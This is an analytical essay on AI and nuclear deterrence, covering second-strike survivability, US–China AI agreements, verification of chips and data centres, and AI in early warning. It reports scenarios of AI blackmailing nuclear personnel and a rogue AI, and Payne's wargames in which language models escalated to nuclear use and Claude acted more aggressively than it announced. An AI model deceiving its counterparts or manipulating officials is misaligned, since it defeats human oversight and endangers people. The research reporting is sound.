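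He does concede one scenario, in which AI could identify, manipulate or blackmail the people who run a nuclear force. Disconnecting the computers would not help then, and he says he is "not sure what could be done". He considers this far-fetched, but it would not require mind control, since bribery and extortion already work on some people. Two-person rules and separate chains of command make it harder, and the attacker would again have to corrupt enough people at the same time.

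### Whether defenders would have time

Most of these countermeasures take time. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could overturn mutual deterrence. In a related post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to make it practical to develop and deploy the technology needed for a disarming strike. On this view, the present state of sonar or missile defence is weak evidence of whether deterrence will hold, because the leading country would be using technology that its rival had not yet imagined.

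Fearon fairly objects that if one may credit AI with any ability the laws of physics allow, every threat becomes possible and no policy makes sense. But the question of speed does not depend on that assumption. Winter-Levy accepts that deterrence depends on how quickly AI progress becomes military advantage compared with how quickly the threatened country adapts. If the first is faster, even for a while, a window of vulnerability opens.

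Nuclear forces change slowly. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory point out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. They conclude that the current American plan cannot guarantee security by itself. They propose preparing many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed, and they admit that this could start an arms race.

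Forces can sometimes adapt quickly even when their weapons are slow to replace. An army can put up nets and build dummy trucks in weeks. A navy can change its patrol routes almost at once, though it cannot make an existing submarine much quieter. The attacker must also build hardware, and sensors across an ocean would take years. Mobile missiles seem the most exposed to a sudden advance, since better software could find them in satellite images that governments already collect. They are also the quickest to protect, provided that their owner recognises the danger.

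Deterrence might fail even if a country's nuclear forces can survive a first strike. Generous and colleagues name three ways this could happen: an attack that nobody can attribute, a crisis that AI-enabled weapons escalate from minor clashes to major war, and a rogue AI that does not respond to threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists better tracking and attacks by autonomous weapons, but also the possibility that AI advice makes military leaders more likely to choose war. Pruet and colleagues add the chance that a codebreaking advance would let someone forge or read messages in a crisis. Fearon's argument is much stronger against the fear of a disarming strike than against these other risks, since a country whose submarines are perfectly safe can still retaliate against the wrong enemy.

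### When fear is enough

Brundage described the danger that a government might strike because it expects to lose its deterrent. The editors of the volume that contains Fearon's essay, drawing on Karl Mueller's chapter, argue against Fearon that this danger remains even if the government is mistaken and a disarming strike could never work. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, expect countries whose deterrent seems threatened to take high-risk steps to preserve it.

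Those steps could include the Cold War measures of launch on warning and advance authority to fire. Winter-Levy adds that launchers driven faster to avoid detection will have more accidents. A frightened government may also be more willing to hand decisions to machines, since Horowitz (2026) finds that confidence in a second strike makes dangerous uses of AI less likely. Fearon does not deny any of this. He thinks a deliberate first strike is improbable and mutual fear in a crisis is the more likely danger. His remedy for both is to make retaliatory forces harder to destroy.

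China's nuclear build-up may be a response to fear that its arsenal is exposed, but the evidence can be read in other ways. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found three fields with about 320 new missile silos. Silos are easy to find, but an attacker has to aim at least one warhead at each, whether or not it holds a missile. Even at one warhead per silo, that would use up about 18% of the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed. Silos also suit a force that launches on warning, and China is developing an early-warning system. On this reading, China has been building silos to keep its ability to retaliate despite American surveillance, precise weapons and missile defence.

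The same silos would also make sense if China wanted nuclear parity with the United States, as many in Washington believe, or a nuclear shield behind which it could use force against Taiwan. It could have several motives at once. China started digging before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and before Trump announced Golden Dome, so neither can have prompted the decision to build them. If AI-driven fear matters, it should affect China's later decisions about how many silos to fill, how many warheads to keep ready to fire, and whether to add more weapons that can evade missile defence.

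Steps that protect one country's second-strike capability can alarm its rivals. Deterrence could therefore hold, in that no country could disarm another, while accidents and arms races became more likely than they are now. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge this possibility and call for regular contact between nuclear planners and AI developers, a search for software flaws in command systems, and less official talk of AI as a wonder weapon.

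### What would show that a second strike had become vulnerable

Strong evidence against this view would be a trial in which a navy tracked all its own patrolling missile submarines at once, accurately enough to attack them, for weeks, while their crews were free to use decoys and invent new tricks. A report that AI had found one submarine would prove little, since navies have found submarines before. An equivalent trial for mobile missiles would have to account for their movement while the attacking warheads were in flight. For command systems, a test team would have to disable the main links and every backup at the same time. A missile defence would have to stop repeated large salvoes that included decoys new to its software. No government has announced such a result, and one that obtained it would probably keep it secret.

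Outsiders would therefore have to watch what governments do with their forces. If Britain, which launches nuclear weapons only from submarines, urgently began buying a second kind of launcher, that would suggest its tests had gone badly. If the United States went back to keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, which it stopped doing in 1968, that would suggest the same about American tests. Neither move would be conclusive, because a government might also act out of unfounded fear.

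An attacker's preparations to find submarines would be easier to see than its preparations to find missiles on trucks. Tracking submarines across an ocean would take so many sensors and drones that rivals would almost certainly notice. Finding the trucks could take only better analysis of existing satellite images, which needs no new equipment outside a data centre, and Winter-Levy warns that other countries might not know the analysis had improved. If rivals see no preparations, that is fairly good evidence that submarines are still safe, but much weaker evidence that missiles on trucks are.

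## The view that rivals can agree on limits

Some of the fear that drives nuclear powers to dangerous precautions comes from not knowing what their rivals are doing. Advocates of negotiated limits think governments can reduce that fear by agreement, even if they don't yet trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of their nuclear agreements while each was still preparing to fight the other.

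### The American and Chinese cases

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Carnegie Endowment (2026) conceded that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the United States and China, but considered 2026 much better than 2024. It argued that some protections, such as tighter security at biological laboratories, only work if every country adopts them, and that the two leading AI powers need to lay the foundation for a global discussion. It also recommended involving AI companies, because they understand the systems best, as long as governments take the companies' commercial interests into account.

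The official Chinese case is similar. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to govern AI together and should discuss global rules. Researchers at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggest starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is a sensible place to start because neither government would have to give up anything it wants for itself. A commentary on the website China-US Focus blames the arms race between the two countries partly on a lack of trust and working communication channels.

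Beijing's other interest in these talks is to keep AI safety from becoming a pretext for technological barriers, by which it means measures such as American chip controls. An accident with a military AI system could hurt both countries whatever their motives for discussing it, even if an American sceptic is right that the country in second place always likes rules that would slow the leader.

### Building confidence and limiting arms

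Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, distinguishes two kinds of agreement that news reports often conflate. Arms control limits what a country may build or deploy, usually with some way to verify compliance. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without changing forces. Lonergan classifies the AI agreements of 2026 as confidence-building measures because they include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them.

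The best-known model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies signed in 1972. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft shadowed each other at very close range. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and it banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

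The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not require either navy to give up ships. It needed no inspectors, because each navy could see from its own decks whether the other was following the rules. By most accounts, dangerous encounters became rarer. But rules of this kind prevent accidents much better than they prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea to contest their right to be there.

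In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed extending the idea to aircraft, ships and other vehicles that operate without direct human control, through an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. If a crewed ship swerves toward another, the second captain can assume that somebody chose to do it, but an uncrewed ship might swerve because of an order, a software fault, or two programs reacting to each other in a way that neither designer foresaw. An agreement could set minimum distances, have autonomous vehicles show a recognisable signal, and give officers a place to discuss what went wrong. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) applied similar thinking to the Indo-Pacific, where militaries are adopting uncrewed systems that most of them have little experience of operating.

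Navies would probably not agree to disclose everything about how their drones behave. If the United States announced that its drone ships always turn away at 500 metres, Chinese captains could herd them wherever they liked. Navies would have to disclose enough to prevent collisions and keep the rest secret.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It does not cover the sensors and software that inform that decision. Lora Saalman of SIPRI called the statement an important point of agreement, but noted signs that both countries were bringing AI deeper into nuclear and related systems.

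CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* reported that Xi proposed a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" at the Beijing summit of May 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, a Greek newspaper, Xi wants a predictable relationship in which Washington does not obstruct China's rise, while Trump was mainly interested in opening China's market. Xi was not using "strategic stability" in its nuclear sense, so the two leaders can both endorse it without agreeing on anything about weapons.

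The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Around the same time, American officials proposed to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). A day later, though, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (American text in Lonergan's article; Chinese text in Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

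The understanding most directly relevant to war came out of the Shenzhen summit of 19 November. Scott Bessent described it on CNBC the next day, and the Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: dialogue | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet again by November | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet again in November |
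| September: channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| November: human control | Humans involved in military decisions, and no autonomy for major military actions | The two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |

The September texts match closely except in vocabulary. That difference could matter if Washington thinks it has promised to report only incidents with its most advanced systems, while Beijing expects reports of incidents with any AI system.

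The November texts differ much more. Xinhua reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control and for closer coordination on security risks, but it does not mention military operations. The public therefore knows the military terms mainly from Bessent, a treasury secretary who speaks for only one side. His account also contains two standards. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first standard would bar a drone from choosing even a single target without a person, while the second would allow it unless the attack counted as major, a term nobody has defined. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, likewise noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

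Bessent may still have reported the meeting accurately. China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control, so the promise fits Chinese policy. But in a dispute, Beijing could truthfully say that it had never published the terms.

It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had promised a session by then. On 10 November Bessent expected talks in Shenzhen on shared testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. A week later the talks were still due, and officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,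 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Paris and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to let outsiders test their systems "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

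The Paris Call includes companies that build some of the most capable models, which no agreement between Washington and Beijing has done. If OpenAI noticed one of its models misbehaving dangerously, it could tell the other signatories without waiting for a government to decide. The benefit for nuclear rivals is small because the signatories control hardly any of the weapons in question.

Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Independent oversight would go well beyond anything the United States and China have accepted. At Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).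 A framework that binds the United States within a year therefore looks unlikely.

### What the experts proposed

The most detailed ideas for a US–Chinese agreement come from outside government. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, which had met 11 times by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025). Its members found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, so they wrote a glossary.

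In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Reuters described the proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might have minutes to decide whether the rival government had ordered the attack. Jiang would ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect power grids, banks and hospitals. He wants a common definition of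 "meaningful human control" because the two governments could otherwise use the phrase for very different amounts of automation.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Suppose one country's defensive software reacts to suspicious activity and the other country's software treats the reaction as an attack. A quick message that the first move was unauthorised, or that officials were still investigating it, might stop the exchange. But a real attacker could send the same message, so how much it reassures depends on how each side normally behaves.

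In a hypothetical case, a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a strange intrusion is a deliberate attack. It believes that a rival whose software had malfunctioned would call to explain 90 per cent of the time, and that an attacker would fake such a call 30 per cent of the time. A call then lowers the chance of an attack to about 8 per cent, while silence raises it to about 64 per cent. If the rival would explain an accident only 30 per cent of the time, the government would learn nothing from either a call or silence.

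China's record on hotlines is poor. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. In her view, no one in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. A hotline could do harm if Washington expected prompt calls and Beijing kept to its usual delays, because the Americans would read too much into the silence. Regular test messages would at least show each government how quickly the other answers.

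Responsibility for AI is also awkwardly placed in both governments. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, but the September dialogue took place within trade negotiations, and Bessent has been its main American spokesman. Military officers would need to take part in talks about an incident involving drones or command networks. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as a precedent. American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea under that agreement since 1998. They conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024, so the channel was closed during a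 dispute, when the two governments most need one.

### Why inspection is so hard

Unlike a hotline, a limit on AI needs inspectors, at least if either side has much to gain by cheating. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in 2020 why arms control is so rare, given that an arms race costs both sides money and often leaves them where they began. They argued that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side often expose so much that they endanger the other.

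Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases. Saddam Hussein's government had destroyed most of its banned weapons but resisted full inspection, partly because it feared that what the inspectors learned would help the United States attack it. The fear had some basis, as American intelligence did use the UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. The US government took the resistance as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

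The two requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country gains 1,000 by cheating on an AI agreement undetected and loses 250 if it is caught. Cheating then has a negative expected value only if the chance of detection is above 80 per cent. Suppose also that the inspected country loses 2 in exposed secrets for each percentage point of detection, or 160 at 80 per cent. If the agreement is worth only 100 to that country, it will accept inspections that catch at most half of all violations, and at that level cheating still gains it 375 on average. A technique that cut the loss from exposed secrets to 0.5 per point would reduce the loss at 80 per cent to 40, and the agreement could work.

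Inspections would expose more secrets with AI than they did with missiles. Unlike a missile, a trained model is a computer file that an inspector could copy, and the methods for training it may fit into a few pages of notes. A thorough inspection of an AI laboratory could therefore hand over the technology that both sides are competing to develop. A list of the most important data centres would also serve as a target list for anyone planning the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on. In the United States, most of the secrets belong to private companies, which would have their own objections to inspection.

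In a later article, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that dual-use technology is easiest to control when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, or when the technology is not spread through the whole economy. AI is difficult in both respects, because the same chips can train a chatbot or a targeting system, and hospitals, banks and schools all use AI.

### Chips, data centres and guarantees in hardware

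AI has one physical bottleneck, which is the very large number of specialised chips needed to train the most capable models. Only a few companies can make these chips. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 150 to 200 megawatts, as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. The first American–Soviet limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972, also relied on satellite evidence. The two governments counted missile silos and submarines rather than warheads because satellites could not photograph the warheads.

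Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Inspectors could learn more by checking a random sample of chips. If a country declares a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that took part. The required sample depends on the share of chips involved rather than the total number. If better algorithms let the country do the same run with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance of detection. Sampling would also miss any chips the country had not declared.

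An agreement would first need a reliable list of AI chips. Inspectors could start from the factories' production records and follow each chip to a data centre. This would be easier for future chips than for the millions already sold, some through smugglers. As China makes more of its own chips, inspectors would also need access to its factories.

Hardware-enabled guarantees would build part of the checking into the chips. A tamper-resistant component in or beside each chip would record how its owner used it, or would block certain uses, such as joining an unapproved training run above an agreed size. The component could then send inspectors a signed yes-or-no answer without revealing the model or code. In the invented example above, this would lower the exposure per point of detection.

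In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed comparable prototypes for nuclear inspections. These measured a sealed container of plutonium and showed only a green or red light, so an inspector could confirm an agreed property without learning how the weapon worked. No treaty has used them. One obstacle is that each side has to trust a device the other might have built or altered.

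That obstacle would be just as serious for AI chips. The owner keeps the chip in its own building and can spend months trying to break the lock, while China has every reason to suspect a lock designed in America. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, over suspected back doors in the chips it sold to China. Both governments might accept a component that each could examine and take apart, but its designers would have to prove that it withstands attack by a state, and companies would need years to replace today's chips. Hardware guarantees are a promising subject for joint research in 2026, but a treaty could not yet rely on them.

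### A cartel instead of mutual limits

Vaynman and Volpe have also discussed a less demanding form of cooperation, an "AI cartel", in which the leading powers would work together to keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading to others, without necessarily limiting themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear weapons. While enlarging their own arsenals, they jointly promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which barred most countries from acquiring such weapons.

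A cartel suits two governments that do not trust each other, because each would spend most of its effort watching third parties. It also fits the Tsinghua suggestion of starting with terrorists and criminals. But China would have to restrict open-weight models, which have brought Chinese companies users around the world, and American companies would have to give up some customers too. Either government could gain by quietly supplying a friend, which is how cartels usually fail. If Russia and Europe were left out, they would have reason to speed up their own programmes. A cartel would also not ease the two members' fear of each other, so it could only supplement other measures for strategic stability.

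### A promise that nobody can inspect

Human control of a weapon is especially hard to verify because it depends on software and routine, which don't change how the weapon looks from outside. An inspector could watch a Chinese officer approve every shot a drone takes, and the crew could switch the drone to automatic after the inspector left.

This matters less than it seems for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. No government wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf, so each would probably leave that decision to humans even without the 2024 promise. The promise mostly confirms what both sides already had reason to believe.

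Militaries have more reason to break the Shenzhen understanding. Waiting for a human takes time, and in a fight between drone swarms or cyber defences the slower side may lose. The two militaries therefore face a trust dilemma, like the one in the race to superintelligence. Neither can verify that the other is complying, so the understanding does little to stop a military that expects the other to cheat. It also allows a good deal of automation, because a commander who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds is "involved" in the decision, though perhaps not in control of it.

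The promise can still be useful inside each government. An American or Chinese officer who objects to an automatic weapon can now cite the president's word, and officials who write requirements for new systems can demand a step at which a person must approve an attack. After an incident, each side can ask the other to explain how its actions were consistent with the leaders' agreement. The promise would be more useful if China published the terms and both governments defined "major". A shared text would make a violation recognisable, although it would not let anyone inspect a drone.

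### A first step that both sides could check

The easiest step to verify would be a monthly test of the incident channel, with each government recording how long the other takes to reply. The test would not impose any limits, but it would provide evidence of how each government behaves, whereas now there are only announcements.

Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft near Taiwan and in the South China Sea would go further, and they look like the best candidate for a first real limit. Each military could monitor an Autonomous Incidents Agreement with its own cameras and radar, as the 1972 agreement relied on what sailors saw, so neither side would have to open a laboratory, reveal its software or accept a foreign component in its chips. Both sides would know if a drone came closer than the agreed distance, regardless of whether a person or a program had steered it. The defence ministries would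 have to negotiate these rules, which would bring soldiers into talks that trade officials have led so far.

On AI development, the two governments could begin by exchanging lists of their largest data centres, with location and power capacity, and checking them by satellite. The lists would not show what the chips were doing, and a country could hide smaller sites. But each government could use them to estimate roughly how fast the other was expanding, and either would find it hard to explain an undeclared site the size of a small town. Commercial satellite images already reveal many of these sites, so a government would give up little secrecy by taking part.

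## Whether AI in warning and command systems makes crises harder to control

A president with a few minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons depends on sensors, the software that interprets their data and the officers who pass on the result. AI could be used at each of these points without breaking the promise to keep humans in control of the launch order. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if governments turn the principle into operational safeguards.

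### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles the system showed. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody knows how close the false alarm came to causing a war.

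Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that the United States is modernising its nuclear command network. AI could recognise a launch sooner, which could give leaders more time to think, as Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. But developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones, and an adversary might hack it or feed it false signals.

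### What a better detector would change

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without an attack. Over a million days, the system would detect 99 of the 100 expected attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. Raising the detection rate to 99.9 per cent would barely change that figure, but cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 50 per cent.

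Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, could cancel this improvement. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the original system produces ten false alarms and the better system produces one. If officers believe one in ten of the original system's false alarms but every alarm from the better system, they pass one false warning up the chain of command with either system.

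A second sensor helps more if it fails independently of the first. If satellites and radar each have the original error rates and their errors are unrelated, an alarm from both is real about 99 per cent of the time. If one in ten of the satellites' false alarms also appears on the radar display, perhaps because the same software interprets both, the figure falls to about 50 per cent. Merging every sensor into one AI system could therefore make warning less reliable, even if the new system analyses each sensor's data better than the previous one did. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer suggest keeping several sources and systems so that operators can check one against another.

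### From intelligence to advice

Intelligence agencies try to judge whether a rival is preparing to attack well before any missile alarm. They combine satellite images, intercepted messages and reports of troop movements, and AI can search far more of this material than analysts can. The Soviet Union used an early computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the Soviets fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. Its biased results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

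VRYAN's main fault was its data, which better software would not have corrected. Modern systems would have a similar gap, because governments keep many nuclear near misses secret, leaving little evidence of why leaders held back. Chernavskikh and Palayer also distinguish puzzles, such as where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as whether the leader who fired it intends to stop there. AI is good at puzzles, but it has much less evidence for inferring intentions from actions.

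Military decision-support systems can describe a situation, predict what will happen next, and recommend a response. Even a system that only describes the situation can influence a decision through its wording and layout. An officer who sees "launcher movement, purpose unknown" may react differently from one who sees "possible strike preparation", even though both labels could fit the same satellite image.

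### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models handle a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

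The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Payne wrote seven scenarios, including a dispute over minerals, a threat to a government's survival and fear of an imminent first strike. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines ranging from 12 to 20 turns.

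On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The program also simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

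Payne reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. The first figure may be slightly too high because his scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual strike on a military target, so a game with only the threat would also count as nuclear use. The table gives the results for each model, and the win rates exclude games a model played against a copy of itself.

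| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, in games without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, in games with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident raised its chosen action to the maximum. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

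GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne concedes that the deadline scenarios also differed in content, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

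The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. Whichever side chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats against cities shifted less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. In the first-strike scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate. A model trying to win under these rules might use nuclear weapons in the game without being inclined to recommend them to a real president.

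Payne's tournament also had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained. Payne reports that in 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found the models significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. But people use nuclear weapons in war games too. Schwartz and Horowitz describe games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack.

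Twenty-one games are also too few to establish how often a model would do something rare. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 games, but a model that did so one time in ten would have about a 23 per cent chance of avoiding it in all 14. Payne stressed that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he expected newer versions to replace these three models soon. His results are better evidence that a model's advice can change sharply with the framing of a crisis than of how often any model would recommend a nuclear strike.

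### Different ideas of deterrence

Payne's models sometimes misread one another. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, which Payne considers a deliberate strategy. GPT-5.2, usually more restrained, attributed the mismatch to Claude's poor self-control. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that governments could build a similar misunderstanding into the AI that advises them, because they do not all mean the same thing by deterrence.

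Western deterrence relies mainly on threatening a response. The Russian term *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and it can include acting first. In Russian doctrine, it describes a continuous effort, in peace and war, that combines nuclear threats with conventional weapons, information operations and diplomacy. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep an opponent uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, whereas Western strategists tend to prefer clearer signals.

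Suppose that Russia moves nuclear-capable missiles toward a border to make NATO hold back. An American system that associates such movements with an attack might recommend a higher alert. A Russian system based on the assumption that pressure restrains opponents might predict that NATO will hold back, and then classify the higher alert as preparation for a strike. Neither system would have malfunctioned, but together they would have made the crisis worse. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts deliberately but doesn't expect its rival to see the action as an escalation.

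Zatsepina presents this as a conceptual argument and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. Human analysts in the West often make the same mistake by assuming that Russian strategists reason as they do. An AI adviser that knew Russian doctrine well might even correct a hurried official. The danger is greater if the official cannot see the assumptions behind the AI's recommendation and considers it more objective than a colleague's opinion. Training each side's systems on the other's doctrine would help, although Russia deliberately leaves parts of its doctrine ambiguous.

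### Perimeter and automated threats

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership had been killed, came closer than any other known system to automating a nuclear launch. In the usual account, once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

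Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch missiles on a false warning. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that it was meant to calm leaders faced with an uncertain warning. If they trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths, they could wait. But some of its sensors might have registered an earthquake or a nuclear accident during a communications failure as an attack. The officers in the bunker were the last check, and they would have had little information to help them recognise a false alarm.

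A government could also use automation to make a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A threat to start a suicidal war is hard to believe while a person can still back out, so a leader might similarly connect nuclear weapons to a machine that will fire if an opponent crosses a line.

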